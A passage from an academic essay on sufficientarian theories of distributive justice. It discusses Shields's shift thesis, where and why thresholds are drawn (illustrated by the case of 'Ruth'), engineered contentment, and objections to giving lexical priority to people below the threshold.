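| Drop | 0.25 | 0.25 | 150 | 44.5 |
| Cut-off | 0 | 0 | 150 | 0 |

Under the bend, taxing the person at 110 is almost ten times worse than taxing the richer person, which is the verdict Shields wants. Under the cut-off, the tax makes the outcome no worse, whoever pays it. The drop contains a shift and gives further benefits some weight, but it still gives no reason to prefer taxing the richer person. Someone who adopts it cares about the total above the threshold but not about who gets it, which is the weaker version of the negative thesis. So the shift thesis alone doesn't settle the tax case. Shields defends views that also keep a concern with distribution above the threshold, and he calls these views "positive shift-sufficientarianism".

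The example assumes that the tax reduces both people's welfare by the same amount. Real taxes take money, and losing the same sum usually reduces a rich person's welfare less. If the person at 1,000 lost only one unit and the person at 110 lost five, the drop would also favour taxing the richer person, because less welfare would be lost overall. Under the cut-off, it still wouldn't matter which of them was taxed.

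Reading the shift as a fall in weight fits the drop but not the bend. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* describes the shift as one that "merely weakens" our reasons to benefit people who have enough. Huseby writes that on Shields's view benefits below the threshold matter "disproportionately more". Axelsen, Nielsen and Vandamme (2017) give a similar reading in *Introduction*, which opens a journal symposium on Shields's 2016 book *Just Enough*. They take the shift to give priority to people who lack enough. On the bend, though, a unit has a weight of 1.01 for someone at 99 and 0.999 for someone at 101, so crossing the threshold changes the weight less than moving two units anywhere below it.

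In one respect the bend makes gains above the threshold matter more. If the weight kept falling as fast as it does below 100, it would be 0.5 at 150 and zero at 200. With the shift, it is 0.95 at 150. The wording of the thesis would also permit the weight to start rising at the threshold, though Timmer rules this out by making priority for people below the threshold essential to sufficientarianism.

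The last column of the table concerns the two futures in which everyone has enough, the modest one with everyone at 110 and the flourishing one at 1,000. Under the bend, moving from the modest future to the flourishing one is worth more than three times as much, per person, as lifting someone from 0 to the threshold. Under the drop, it is worth less than a third as much. A person can therefore accept the shift thesis whether they think gains above the threshold matter a great deal or hardly at all.

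### Reasons that we can meet in full

Shields gives two explanations of why there should be a shift at all, and the more important one relies on what he calls satiable reasons. He takes the idea from Joseph Raz, who called a principle satiable if people can meet its demands completely. If you need money for a bus ticket, I have a reason to give you the fare. Once you have the fare, that reason is gone, though I may have other reasons to give you money.

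Suppose we have two reasons to benefit people. One is an ordinary prioritarian reason, which has a weight of 1.1 for someone at 0 and falls by 0.001 per unit all the way up. The other is a satiable reason to free people from deprivation, which has a weight of 0.9 at 0 and falls by 0.009 per unit until it runs out at 100. Their combined weight is 2 at the bottom and 1 at the threshold. The line bends at the threshold because only the prioritarian reason remains above that point. How much further gains matter depends entirely on the prioritarian reason, whose weight we cannot infer from the satiable one.

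Shields's other explanation involves reasons that never run out. For example, one reason might have a weight of 5 at every level, while another starts at 10 and loses 0.05 per unit. They are equal at level 100, and above that the constant reason is weightier. Shields calls the point where they cross a shift. Whether he is right depends on how reasons combine. If only the weightier reason counts, the weight falls to 5 at level 100 and then stays there, so the rate of decline changes abruptly. But if we add the reasons together, the total falls from 15 at level 0 to 10 at level 100 and keeps falling at the same rate above that.

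The explanation is more convincing when the reasons conflict. Shields applies it to custody, where parents have an interest in raising their own children and children have an interest in the best possible upbringing. He holds that a parent is good enough to keep custody unless the child's gain from the best available alternative outweighs the parent's interest. If that interest has a weight of 10, a child who would gain 8 from moving should stay, and a child who would gain 12 should go. Here the crossing point does settle what to do, but it is an unusual threshold because the same parent could be good enough in one town and not in another with a better carer.

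Timmer (2021), in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, argues that a single reason can also produce a discontinuity. Suppose we care only about equal opportunity. People in extreme poverty can't pursue opportunities at all, so we must first make sure they have enough to do so. Among those who have enough, large differences in wealth still give some people far better opportunities than others, so we must also limit those differences. The rule for distributing benefits changes at the threshold even though the reason stays the same.

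Timmer's example also shows that not every shift can be drawn as a line on a graph. Each schedule above gives a weight for a person at a given level, whatever anyone else has. Under an egalitarian rule above the threshold, though, how much it matters to benefit someone at 150 depends on whether the others are at 150 or 1,000.

### How much autonomy is enough

Shields's fullest example of a satiable reason concerns autonomy, which he describes as living by one's own authentic judgments. In *The Principle of Sufficient Autonomy*, a chapter of *Just Enough*, Shields (2017) argues from our reason to form beliefs about the good life under conditions of freedom. To do this, a person has to be well informed, able to give reasons for her views, and disposed to discuss them with others. She doesn't need the greatest possible autonomy.

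Shields uses this principle to defend compulsory schooling. Some parents in traditional communities want to take their children out of school early, and Shields grants that those children may go on to flourish. But he thinks they must also be free, and that freedom matters in addition to how well their lives go. Once a person has enough autonomy to be free, we may still have reason to give her more. Shields imagines a woman, Bernadette, who has many options, makes long-term plans, and can usually spot contradictions in her thinking. More autonomy might make her happier, but she is already free without it.

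Huseby is sympathetic to the principle but finds it badly underspecified. He asks what exactly is satiable. It might be autonomy itself, so that a person could have all the autonomy there is. But then the threshold is so high that more options or better powers of deliberation would make no practical difference to anyone above it, and the principle looks like a version of the negative thesis. Huseby compares this to an imagined case in which a perfectly nourished person takes extra vitamin D and gets a nice tan. The vitamin benefits that person without making them better nourished.

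Alternatively, people might be able to have more autonomy than the principle requires. Huseby says Shields then needs to specify how much it requires, and that passages in the book suggest different levels. In one, Shields discusses a house buyer who doesn't know the risks of a purchase but knows how to find out. Huseby thinks that our reasons to make this buyer better informed disappear at that point rather than change, since it is now up to the buyer to call a surveyor. Elsewhere, Shields links sufficient autonomy to being able to decide freely whether one wants more of it. Huseby replies that a severely oppressed person with very few options might pass that test.

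Shields concedes that his view would be open to his own objection if nobody could have more than sufficient autonomy. He says he meant that people can have more, and may have reasons to want more, but that their freedom doesn't depend on it. He also thinks that a threshold can exist even if nobody can say exactly where it is, and that moral principles may be vague.

This is enough for Shields's main purpose. If some increases in autonomy make a person free and others only make her happier, then one of our reasons for increasing autonomy stops applying at some point. But Huseby's example of the oppressed person shows that it matters a good deal where that point is, and a government deciding when children may leave school will need to locate it more precisely.

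Huseby also asks whether sufficient autonomy is valuable for its own sake if its point is to make people free. This matters because Shields's positive thesis requires reasons that are not merely instrumental. Shields answers that autonomy is part of freedom, not just a means to it, because nothing else could take its place. But a means can be irreplaceable without being a part, since nobody can play the violin without oxygen, yet oxygen isn't part of playing it. It is still plausible that freedom partly consists in autonomy, which is the claim Shields needs.

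### Nielsen's case for keeping the negative thesis

Huseby wants more detail, while Lasse Nielsen (2017) doubts that sufficientarians need the shift at all. Shields draws one line with a bend in it, but in *Shielding Sufficientarianism from the Shift*, Nielsen proposes two lines, one for our strong reason to bring people up to the threshold and another for whatever weaker reasons take over above it. These pictures can describe the same view, since adding a satiable reason to an ordinary one produces a bend. But Nielsen's version raises the question of how the two kinds of reason compare when they conflict.

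Suppose we weigh bringing people up to the threshold against rewarding responsibility. One person is below the threshold, and another is above it but has behaved much more responsibly. If fairness gives us a strong enough reason to reward responsibility, we might have to help the person who already has enough. Nielsen thinks no real sufficientarian could accept this, because bringing people up to the threshold would become just one consideration among many.

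If the reason to bring people up to the threshold instead has lexical priority, Nielsen says, Shields faces the same complaint that he makes about others. And if equality governs what happens above the threshold, Shields will be hard to tell apart from an egalitarian like Temkin who also cares about other values.

Shields agrees that the complaint applies to lexical priority, which he rejects. He doesn't believe any disadvantage is so important that relieving a tiny amount of it matters more than every other benefit. He also thinks Nielsen is too strict about what counts as sufficientarianism. If only people who put equality above everything else counted as egalitarians, all egalitarians would have to accept levelling down.

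Nielsen's own defence of the negative thesis concerns the numbers in examples like these. In a case adapted from Shields, the threshold is 5. In one world, six people are all at 5. In a second world, one of them is at 5 and the other five are at 1,000. The second world is worse for nobody and far better for five people, but a sufficientarian who accepts the negative thesis can't call it better on that basis.

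Nielsen calls this an illusion of numbers. If someone at 5 already has a stable income, good housing, good health, an autonomous life and decent schools for their children, Nielsen thinks it is meaningless to ask what having two hundred times as much of all that would be. A person could have two hundred times as much money, but critics of sufficiency seldom think money is what ultimately matters. Nielsen adds that four loaves of bread are worth far more to someone who is starving than to someone who isn't, so the step from 1 to 5 is not comparable with the step from 996 to 1,000.

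Bread does less for the well fed, but the numbers are supposed to measure how much people benefit, so they already reflect this. The objection to 1,000 is stronger, since such a life is hard to imagine. But the case doesn't require such a large number. Twenty more years of good health would be a large benefit to people who have enough, and that is easy to imagine.

Shields also replies that, on the negative thesis, huge inequalities above the threshold wouldn't matter if they existed, and Nielsen can't defend this implication by arguing that such inequalities can't exist. Similarly, a utilitarian who says that slavery would never maximize happiness hasn't explained why it would be acceptable if it did.

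### What applies above the threshold

Shields doesn't say which distributive principle would apply above the threshold. Pierre-Étienne Vandamme, in *Why not More Equality?*, calls Shields's view distinct but partial. He compares it to feminism, which draws attention to particular injustices without having to describe a fully just society, and can be combined with many broader theories. An egalitarian could accept Shields's whole argument and still insist on equality among people who have enough.

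Vandamme suspects Shields has practical reasons for stopping where he does. Deprivation is more urgent than inequality among the comfortable, and voters may be more willing to accept a decent minimum than equal shares. A sufficiency principle also gives clear guidance, whereas many egalitarians say justice favours levelling down and then appeal to other values to avoid doing it. Vandamme thinks these are respectable reasons for working on sufficiency first, but they don't show that the remaining inequalities are just.

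Shields denies that these were his reasons. He wants to know whether principles of sufficiency are justified, and feasibility depends too much on circumstances to settle that. Changing nothing is often the most feasible option, but that doesn't justify it. He admits that his view is partial, but thinks any plausible sufficientarianism has to be, and that a definition should leave room for different views about what happens above the threshold.

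That is a reasonable way to define a family of views, but it leaves the tax case, which gave Shields his reason to abandon the negative thesis, unresolved until someone adds another principle. Either priority or equality would resolve it, but each would give us reason to tax the rich even without the shift thesis.

### Preventing harm and bending the curve

Casal contrasts two readings of the positive thesis. On the one she prefers, sufficiency is about protecting people from particular harms such as hunger, homelessness and insecurity. On the other, which she calls "kinky" prioritarianism, all benefits lie on one continuous scale, and sufficiency is just a point where our reasons to benefit people weaken more abruptly.

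She sees several differences. Thinking in terms of harm stresses what is special about pain and destitution, while thinking in terms of a kink stresses how much our reasons to relieve them resemble our reasons to provide pleasure and affluence. People also recognize a call for help from a person without shelter much more readily than an endless claim to higher utility. And when a hungry stranger has eaten enough, more food will not nourish him further, so the reason to feed him clearly no longer applies, though we may still have egalitarian or prioritarian reasons to benefit him. On the kinked scale, by contrast, it is unclear whether the reasons above the threshold are weaker reasons of the same sort or reasons of another sort.

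Casal adds that the kink may be redundant. Suppose money improves people's lives a great deal until they have met their needs, and much less after that. A prioritarian who cares about welfare will then think it much less important to give money to people above that level. The graph for money will have a kink that the prioritarian can explain without mentioning sufficiency.

Casal refers to Shields's graph when she describes the kink, but Shields's satiable reasons are close to the reading she prefers. In the earlier illustration, a reason to relieve deprivation ran out at 100 and a prioritarian reason continued above it. The combined weight of the two reasons has a kink at 100 because, at that point, we have prevented a harm. The two readings are therefore compatible, but Casal's is more informative because it explains why the threshold is where it is.

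The appeal to satiable goods has a limit, which Axelsen and Shields (2025) illustrate with vitamins in *How Thresholds Matter*. Once a person has enough vitamin K, more of it does no good, so there is no reason to care how people divide the surplus. But even very healthy people could live longer, and even very safe people could be safer, so health and security aren't satiable in the same way. Satiable goods can therefore explain why justice should stop at a threshold only if justice is concerned with nothing else.

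In the same article, Axelsen and Shields suggest a new way to understand the negative thesis. They distinguish the demands of justice, which settle how to weigh competing claims, from its bounds, which determine what counts as a claim of justice. They place the shift thesis among the demands, because it leaves people above the threshold with claims that we must weigh. The negative thesis, they think, makes more sense as a statement about the bounds. Someone who already has enough would then be like a person who asks the state for a fiancé or a new best friend. We treat that request as outside the state's business, rather than as a claim with low weight.

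If there is a good argument for such a boundary, it would answer the complaint about the tax, at least as a complaint about justice. Gains above the threshold could still be very valuable, just as a best friend is valuable even though nobody can demand one from the government.

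## One life measured against several thresholds: is the line arbitrary?

Ruth lives in a rich future. She is healthy and content, and her flat is comfortable. A small council governs her society kindly and answers her letters, but she and most other people can't vote for its members, join it or overrule it. Whether Ruth has enough depends on what sufficientarians measure and where they put the threshold.

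### Four standards for one life

On Frankfurt's contentment standard, which concerns only money, Ruth has enough. A broader standard of contentment with life as a whole gives the same result. Such standards are attractive because they defer to a person's own judgement of her life. Davies (2023), in *What Do 'Humans' Need?*, adds that contentment is a real turning point, because a small change in circumstances can take someone from discontent to contentment, and the difference matters morally. Davies thinks the same of the point at which a situation becomes intolerable, and Ruth is well above both points.

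Other sufficientarians appeal to needs. People need some things to survive, such as food and oxygen. They need other things, which may include taking part in social life, to avoid serious harm. Everyone has these needs whatever else they want, so nobody can dismiss them as personal tastes. Ruth has what she needs to survive, and if taking part in social life means having friends, neighbours and work, she has probably met her other needs too. She falls short only if it means taking part in government.

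Axelsen and Nielsen think both standards require too little. They compare two imaginary societies with the same level of welfare. In Succeedia, everyone has enough health, critical thought, political freedom and respect from others. In Squandaria, many people lack one of these, but they have marvellous opportunities to count blades of grass, which they enjoy just enough to make up for the lost welfare. Anyone who looks only at welfare must call the two societies equally good, which Axelsen and Nielsen find implausible. Most readers will probably agree, but partly because counting grass seems trivial. The choice would be harder if Squandarians got their extra welfare from magnificent music.

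On their own standard, freedom from duress, a person has enough when she faces no significant pressure against succeeding in any central area of life. Pressure is significant if it would impede any normal human being. They argue that a claim on others must rest on reasons those others can accept as relevant, whatever their own idea of a good life. A claim to health care passes this test, unlike a claim to more grass. Political freedom is one of the central areas, so Ruth's good health can't make up for her lack of influence.

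Influence is also a positional good, so the value of a person's share depends on how much others have. The council members have far more than Ruth, so she is under duress. If she instead had one vote among ten billion, she might have no more practical control than she has now, but nobody would have more than she did, and she would probably count as having enough. On this standard, her complaint is more about her standing relative to others than about her control.

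In *Sufficiency and the Minimally Good Life*, Hassoun (2021) objects that existing accounts give policymakers too little guidance, and sketches a procedure for locating the threshold. According to *Author Meets Critics*, a PhilEvents notice for her later book *A Minimally Good Life*, the resulting standard is that people should be able to secure relationships, pleasures, knowledge, worthwhile activities and whatever else a reasonable and caring person, free from coercion and constraint, would set as a minimum to aspire to. She bases this standard on concern for our common humanity.

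To apply the procedure to Ruth, we imagine living her life, with her history and character, and ask whether we could be content with it. This is more demanding than asking Ruth herself, who may be too easily pleased. Her life probably passes, since many people have lived at least minimally good lives under governments they couldn't influence. But a caring judge might worry that the council could turn against her tomorrow and she would be unable to stop it.

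### Three complaints about a line

Ruth meets some of the standards and not others partly because they measure different things. A sceptic can accept any of these measures and still ask why it should have a threshold. On a scale of political influence from 0 to 100, for example, the threshold might be 40 and Ruth might score 39.

The philosopher Richard Arneson says that "meaningful agency" comes in degrees, and that no unique level of it gives rise to demands of justice. Timmer treats this remark as a complaint that the threshold is arbitrary, but it reads more naturally as a denial that any threshold exists.

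Another critic may raise the arbitrariness objection proper, agreeing that people need a certain amount of influence but seeing no reason to put the line at 40 rather than 38 or 43. Nielsen (2017), who defends sufficiency, accepts that sufficientarians might need to say more about how to set the threshold.

Someone could also grant that 40 is exactly the right threshold and still object that Ruth loses her priority by gaining a single point. Casal finds it strange that people could "suddenly plummet" from absolute priority to none. Arneson similarly holds that a small change in the things that matter morally shouldn't produce a large change in what we ought to do.

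Timmer makes this last complaint part of the no-threshold objection, but the two need different answers. Evidence that something important changes at 40 would rebut the claim that there is no line, but it wouldn't show that the change is big enough to justify going from absolute priority to none. A sufficientarian who gives people below the line only slightly more weight largely avoids the complaint about plummeting priority, but still has to explain why there is a line at all.

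### Timmer's three claims

Timmer replies to the critics by separating three claims that he thinks all sufficientarians accept. The continuum claim is that at least two of the ranges that matter to justice, such as having less than 40 points of influence and having more, lie on one scale. The priority claim is that we have non-instrumental reasons to prioritize benefits in some ranges over benefits in others. The deficiency claim is that the lower the range, the more priority it has.

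Each claim excludes some other view. Prioritarians put everyone on one scale but don't divide it into ranges, so they reject the priority claim. John Rawls ranked basic liberties above equal opportunity, and equal opportunity above the fair distribution of resources. He therefore accepted the priority claim, but for different goods on different scales. The deficiency claim excludes the odd view that people who already have enough should come first. Under these claims, some surprising people count as sufficientarians. Temkin is an egalitarian who gives special weight to great suffering, and Timmer counts him as a sufficientarian for whom sufficiency plays a minor role.

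Timmer then argues that people plummet because of the priority claim, not because of thresholds. On Rawls's ranking, once a person's basic liberties are secure, she goes from having the highest priority to having none until everyone else's liberties are secure too, even if her own opportunities suffer in the meantime. Rawlsians could therefore be accused of fetishizing priorities, just as sufficientarians are accused of fetishizing thresholds. Timmer thinks the same is true of most other theorists, because anyone who believes that justice concerns several goods needs rules for trading them off, and he counts such rules as priorities. Only theories with a single, simple measure, or with several incomparable measures, avoid this accusation.

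This does not remove the problem. If it is absurd for someone to lose all her priority because of a tiny gain, it is still absurd even though Rawls's theory has the same result, and critics have attacked Rawls for this kind of absolute ranking. As Timmer concedes, prioritarians can also raise the objection without it applying to their own view.

The problem may not spread as far as he thinks, either. A pluralist might count one unit of liberty as worth three units of opportunity at every level. Her rule for trade-offs favours liberty, but nobody plummets, because the step from 39 to 40 counts exactly as much as the step from 40 to 41. People plummet only if a ranking has a break in it, as Rawls's absolute ranking of liberties over opportunities does, and many pluralists' rankings have no such break.

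Timmer's argument does work against a Rawlsian who finds thresholds mysterious. It is hard to say how much liberty matters as much as a given amount of opportunity. It is easier to compare having enough money to escape deprivation with having enough to be very affluent, because both are amounts of the same good. Someone who accepts a ranking between two different goods therefore has little reason to reject a ranking between amounts of a single good.

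### Choosing where to draw the line

Timmer's other reply is to distinguish natural from political sufficientarianism. For a natural sufficientarian, the threshold is a fact to discover, such as how many calories a body needs or how much money a person is actually content with. For a political sufficientarian, the threshold is part of the most plausible account of what people owe each other. For example, perhaps nobody could reasonably reject a guarantee of basic needs, even though no single level of provision is right for everyone everywhere.

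A political threshold can be justified without a natural break at 40, but only if the best account of justice includes a threshold. Prioritarians deny that it does, so the dispute with them continues.

The voting age shows both the appeal and the limits of this reply. Nothing remarkable happens to people when they turn eighteen, but officials need a simple rule, and eighteen is a sensible one. This reason is instrumental, though, and Timmer's priority claim requires non-instrumental reasons. A government can defend a poverty line in the same way without showing that benefits to people just above it matter less in themselves.

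Timmer suggests using fair democratic procedures to settle exactly where the threshold lies. If someone asks why it is 40 rather than 39, it may be enough to answer that citizens chose it fairly and can challenge it. This is a reasonable way to set a minimum income, but it doesn't help Ruth. The question in her case is whether having no say leaves her without enough, and she would have no say in deciding that either.

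Vagueness is less of a problem than critics suppose. Day and night are different even though no exact moment separates them. Suppose 30 points of influence are clearly too few and 50 are clearly enough. Timmer suggests treating people in the grey area as if they were below the threshold, or putting the burden of proof on anyone who says they are above it. This caution is sensible, but if people below the threshold have absolute priority, it only moves the sudden drop in priority from 40 to 50. A gradual decline would avoid the drop. If one more point counts ten times as much as usual for someone at 30, and the extra weight shrinks steadily to nothing at 50, it counts about six times as much for Ruth at 39. But then the view has no sharp line and is again very close to the priority view.

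Davies looks instead for places where a small change makes a large moral difference. Many sufficientarians have thought autonomy provides one. Someone who just manages to plan their own life may differ only slightly from someone who just fails to, yet that difference may be enormously valuable. But some people with severe cognitive disabilities will never be able to form long-term plans, and some of them have good lives because they are happy or belong to loving families. If everyone needs autonomy for a good enough life, none of these people can have a good enough life.

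A defender of the threshold could say that we should bring these people as close to it as possible. Davies answers that this undermines the reason for putting the threshold there. Crossing it was supposed to make the great difference in value, so it is unclear why getting closer should be good for someone who will never cross it. Freedom from duress can go wrong in the opposite way, since a highly dependent person may face no obstacles and still live badly for lack of support. Davies therefore wants sufficientarians to consider how people experience their own lives, either alongside universal standards or instead of them. The argument from disability is persuasive, but it makes the assessment of people like Ruth depend heavily on their own attitudes, and they may be too easily satisfied.

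### Several lines instead of one

Some sufficientarians put more than one threshold on the same scale. In *Sufficiency or Priority?*, Benbaji describes the basic idea of sufficiency as a privileged level of well-being. Benbaji defends several such levels, and Davies reports that one of them is having "person-making capacities", including rationality and the ability to form complex desires. Huseby's lower threshold is having basic needs met, and the higher one is contentment.

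Adding thresholds can make each drop in priority smaller. With one line, the weight of a benefit might fall from 10 to 1. With three, it might fall from 10 to 6, then to 3, then to 1, so that no drop is larger than 4. This suits Benbaji's view, which gives people in lower ranges only weighted priority. But the location of all three lines now has to be defended. That may be worthwhile if each line marks something different, such as survival, personhood and contentment. If the extra lines only make the drops smaller, prioritarianism would be simpler.

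Ruth is above all of these lines. Axelsen and Nielsen reach a different verdict because they set a separate threshold for each central area of life. This makes it hard to compare people who fall short in different areas. If we can either give Ruth a vote or treat her sick neighbour, their theory provides no common scale for comparing the two.

They reply that it really is hard to say whether an unhealthy person is worse off than an uneducated one. Whichever we help, we leave the other under duress, and they think a theory shouldn't hide this. That seems right when the two shortfalls are similar. But if the neighbour is dying, the choice isn't hard, and a theory of justice ought to explain why.

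### What value does the threshold express?

Even if everyone agreed where the line was, we could still ask what is good about crossing it. Segall's *What is the Point of Sufficiency?* is about views on which sufficiency makes outcomes better, not views about what people owe each other. Segall sets the threshold at 20 on a scale of welfare.

Crossing the line can't matter merely because the benefit is good for the recipient. If a spoonful of caviar would give the same welfare to a hungry homeless person and a wealthy connoisseur, sufficientarians would still prefer to give it to the homeless person. The reason also can't be that crossing the line increases total welfare. If the line is at 20, sufficientarians prefer an outcome with people at 21 and 22 to one with people at 19 and 25, although the second total is higher.

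Segall's most interesting case involves only one person, Bob, who has an equal chance of being at 19 or 21. Someone must choose a treatment for him before finding out which.

| | If Bob is at 19 | If Bob is at 21 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment X | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Treatment Y | 19 | 30 | 24.5 |

A sufficientarian who gives any benefit below the line priority over any benefit above it must choose X. A very cautious Bob might agree, but Y has the higher expected welfare, and Segall takes Y to be in Bob's interests. Nobody else is affected, so on her view X seems to be better even though it is better for nobody. A sufficientarian could reply that her principle applies only to conflicts between different people. Segall admits this is coherent but can't see what would justify the restriction.

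If the threshold doesn't reflect what is good for anyone, it must reflect some impersonal value. Egalitarians can appeal to equality, and prioritarians to the greater moral importance of helping people who are worse off. Segall looks for a similar value that sufficientarians could appeal to. The virtue of compassion can't be that value, because a poor person's escape from poverty is just as good if they strike gold without help. Autonomy seems to be good for the person who has it, and it is unclear whether it has any impersonal value as well. Priority for the worse off explains why benefits matter more the worse off someone is, but not why there is a threshold. Segall concludes that sufficientarianism, as a view about the goodness of outcomes, has no foundation.

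He reaches this conclusion partly by treating the end of poverty and oppression as important but derivative, while accepting equality as a fundamental value without testing it. A sufficientarian could insist that freedom from deprivation is fundamental too, which would give it the same status as equality but wouldn't explain where deprivation ends.

If having a say in her society is good for Ruth, a full measure of her welfare already includes it, and without it she has less welfare than she could have. If it isn't good for her, we need some other reason to think the outcome is better when she gets it. Axelsen and Nielsen answer that others owe Ruth respect as an equal. But this is a claim about justice, and someone who wants to use a threshold to judge how good a future is would need a further argument to rely on it.

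### Engineered contentment

All this assumes that Ruth became content in the ordinary way. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider the possibility that people might engineer their own preferences, and those of their children, to be highly satisfied with "tragically mediocre circumstances".

They also point out that the main theories of wellbeing mostly agree, for now, about how to help people. Money, education and health tend to make people happier, give them more of what they want, and help them gain knowledge and friends. People who can redesign themselves could gain some of these benefits without the others. Suppose an engineered Ruth has everything she wants but little knowledge, friendship or appreciation of beauty. She may lack nothing if wellbeing is getting what you want, but a great deal if it also requires those other goods.

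Actual contentment is useless as a threshold in such a world, and it even gives rulers an easy way to meet their obligations. If people have the 50 units of resources they need to be content, and an alteration makes them content with 5, a government could take away nine-tenths of what they have and everyone would still have enough by that standard. A government could meet a standard of tolerability in the same way. Davies recognizes that people's adaptation to bad circumstances is a challenge for any standard based on their attitudes, and deliberate engineering is an extreme version of that challenge.

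Reasonable contentment works better as a threshold, but only if what is reasonable doesn't depend too much on a person's aims. Frankfurt thinks it depends on them a good deal, and the engineers have changed Ruth's aims.

Needs are harder to manipulate than desires. Ruth needs food whether or not she wants it. If someone altered her body so that she thrived on half as much, she really would need less, and nobody would have deceived her. But a threshold that covers only subsistence is too low to rule out a mediocre life.

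Axelsen and Nielsen chose an objective list of central areas partly because people's preferences can adapt to bad circumstances. Ruth has no vote, so she remains under duress even though she is happy without one. But they care about opportunities, and hold that a person who voluntarily refuses one isn't under duress. The council could therefore offer everyone an equal vote after making sure that nobody would want to use it.

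They could reply that the alteration must have damaged Ruth's capacity for critical thought, which is also a central area. If it did, she still lacks enough. But she might reason perfectly well from preferences that someone else chose for her. It would also be hard to say what counts as an obstacle to "any normal human being" if the engineers had altered everyone.

Hassoun's standard should still work if nobody has altered the judge. Such a judge could deny that Ruth's life is minimally good, however pleased she was with it. But the judge also has to imagine that life with Ruth's character, which was engineered and helps make the life seem satisfactory. The standard works only if the judge can understand how Ruth feels without using her feelings to measure how well she is doing.

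Even then, it is a standard for a minimally good life, which a mediocre life may exceed. Ruth might have a vote and intact powers of reasoning, and spend eighty pleasant years with casual friends and undemanding hobbies because her designers left out any wish for great love, discovery or art. She could then have enough on all four standards. Moorhouse and MacAskill would still worry, because they compare her life with the far better ones her society could have made possible.

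## A population in which someone always falls short, and a world with nobody in it

Even a society that agreed on a threshold and worked hard to get everyone over it would leave some people below it, because of incurable diseases or terrible accidents. Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, argues that because of such cases, the duty to get everyone over the threshold seems modest but is overwhelming.

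### How a minimum becomes a maximum

Widerquist assumes that a society can give every healthy person enough income, but can't protect everyone from the illnesses, accidents and crimes that push people below the threshold, even if it spends everything it has. He also assumes that the more it spends, the more people it can bring up to the threshold. He offers no data for these assumptions but thinks they are uncontroversial.

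Suppose this society gives people below the threshold lexical priority, and is thinking of lowering the speed limit by one mile an hour. Drivers would lose a trivial amount of time, and slightly fewer people would die or suffer serious injuries, so the society must lower the limit. If slower traffic costs someone so much income that she no longer has enough, the society can compensate her, but money can't undo a death. The same reasoning applies to the next mile an hour, and the next. It stops only when the roads are perfectly safe, when there are no cars left, or when slower traffic harms the economy so badly that it pushes more people below the threshold than it saves.

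Crisp thought that relieving terrible pain should come before giving chocolates to any number of well-off people. Widerquist points out that the lorries that deliver chocolates sometimes hit people. A society that never put chocolate before preventing such pain would have to close the chocolate industry. It would eventually use everything people could have had above the threshold to prevent rarer and rarer misfortunes, leaving nobody with more than enough.

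Widerquist presents this as an argument against the negative thesis. But as Casal defines it, that thesis applies only once everyone has enough, which never happens in Widerquist's society. The problem comes from giving people below the line lexical priority. A sufficientarian who accepts the negative thesis but gives them only weighted priority can keep at least some of the chocolates.

Widerquist also considers three ways sufficientarians might escape. They could say that the duty covers only people who lack income. A theory about how to divide the proceeds of economic cooperation might say that, but it is hard for a theory about welfare to do so, because a crash can ruin someone's life as thoroughly as poverty can. They could add a higher threshold and say that nothing matters above it. But then the higher threshold becomes the maximum and all the best-off people end up equal, which is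 an odd result for a view meant to allow inequality among the well off. Or they could accept the conclusion. Widerquist thinks anyone who really believed that consumption above the line didn't matter for distributive justice would be willing to do this, and that sufficientarians' reluctance suggests they don't believe it.

Sufficientarians can also defend some surplus on practical grounds. If everyone lived exactly at the threshold, one bad harvest would put millions below it, and a society with nothing to spare would struggle to train surgeons or pay for research. But this defense justifies surplus only as a means of helping people who fall short, so it would not justify a holiday that made nobody safer or more productive.

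### Too much of a good thing

Knight argues that lexical priority is excessive in four ways, and gives a case for each. The threshold is 100 in every case.

| What lexical priority overrides | First outcome | Second outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the benefit | One person at 200, one at 99 | Both at 100 |
| Number of people who benefit | Ten people at 200, one at 99 | All eleven at 100 |
| Responsibility and desert | Saints at 200, sinners at 99 | Saints at 100, sinners at 200 |
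| Fairness above the threshold | 200, 200 and 99 | 300, 100 and 100 |

Anyone who gives lexical priority to people below the threshold must choose the second outcome every time, because it is the only one in which everyone has enough. In the top row, one person loses 100 units so that another can gain one. In the next row, ten people each lose 100 units, and the verdict would be the same for ten billion.

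In the third case, the saints work tirelessly at useful jobs, while the equally talented sinners lounge about or burn down their own houses. We are to assume that the saints deserve 200 units and the sinners 90. The first outcome gives the saints exactly what they deserve and the sinners slightly more. This case will persuade only people who think desert should affect how well off people are, but the first two cases don't depend on that view.

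The last case resembles the upper-limit objection, but sufficientarians can't answer it by adding a second principle for people who have enough. Because someone may fall short here, lexical priority settles the choice before any second principle can apply.

In every case, though, the person who falls short is only one unit below the threshold. If that person were at 10 instead of 99, many people would find the second outcome much easier to accept, at least in the top row. The cases are good evidence against lexical priority, but we can't use them to determine how much weight should replace it.

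Some sufficientarians think that giving up lexical priority has worse implications than keeping it. In *The Sufficientarian Alternative*, Zameska (2020) defends a version of lexical priority using a case of Benbaji's, in which 100,000 young people have a fatal disease. One medicine would let a single patient live a normal life, while the others died within two days. Another, for the same money, would give all 100,000 one very pleasant day. If the pleasant days add up to more welfare, a view that simply adds up weighted benefits requires choosing the second medicine. Zameska finds this at least as hard to accept as the results of lexical priority.

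This is a good objection to unlimited adding, but lexical priority isn't the only way to meet it. Knight mentions views that add benefits together but make it very hard for minor conveniences to outweigh a disaster. He also thinks we already accept some trade-offs of this kind. Suppose an airport can either repair a shabby terminal without injuring anyone, or build a new one that will save ten million passengers a year some time in queues. Construction will probably seriously injure a handful of workers. Most of us would let the airport build, even though no passenger gains very much.

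Knight's weighted alternative balances having enough against the total benefit, the position of the worse off, and responsibility. If the weight on having enough is too high, this view still gives the same result as the lexical one. Suppose each unit below the threshold counts 101 times as much as a unit above it. In the top row of the table, the first outcome is then worth 20,199 and the second 20,200, so the second ranks higher. With a weight of 99, the first ranks higher. Sufficientarians who take this route must say where the threshold is, how much priority the worse off should get, and how much extra weight having enough should carry. Prioritarians only have to say how much priority the worse off should get.

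### One in a million among 100 billion people

The difficulty grows with the population. If only one in a million people fell short in a future population of 100 billion, that would be an extraordinary achievement, but 100,000 people would still lack enough, so it would be false that everyone has enough.

A society could aim instead for a 90 percent chance that nobody falls short. If each person has the same independent risk p of falling short, the chance that nobody does is (1 − p) raised to the power of 100 billion. For this to equal 0.9, p must be about one in a trillion, a million times smaller than the risk in the last paragraph. The figure would be different if many people could fall short together, for example in an epidemic. But if a single shortfall stops a future from being good enough, hardly any large future will be good enough, however well people live in it.

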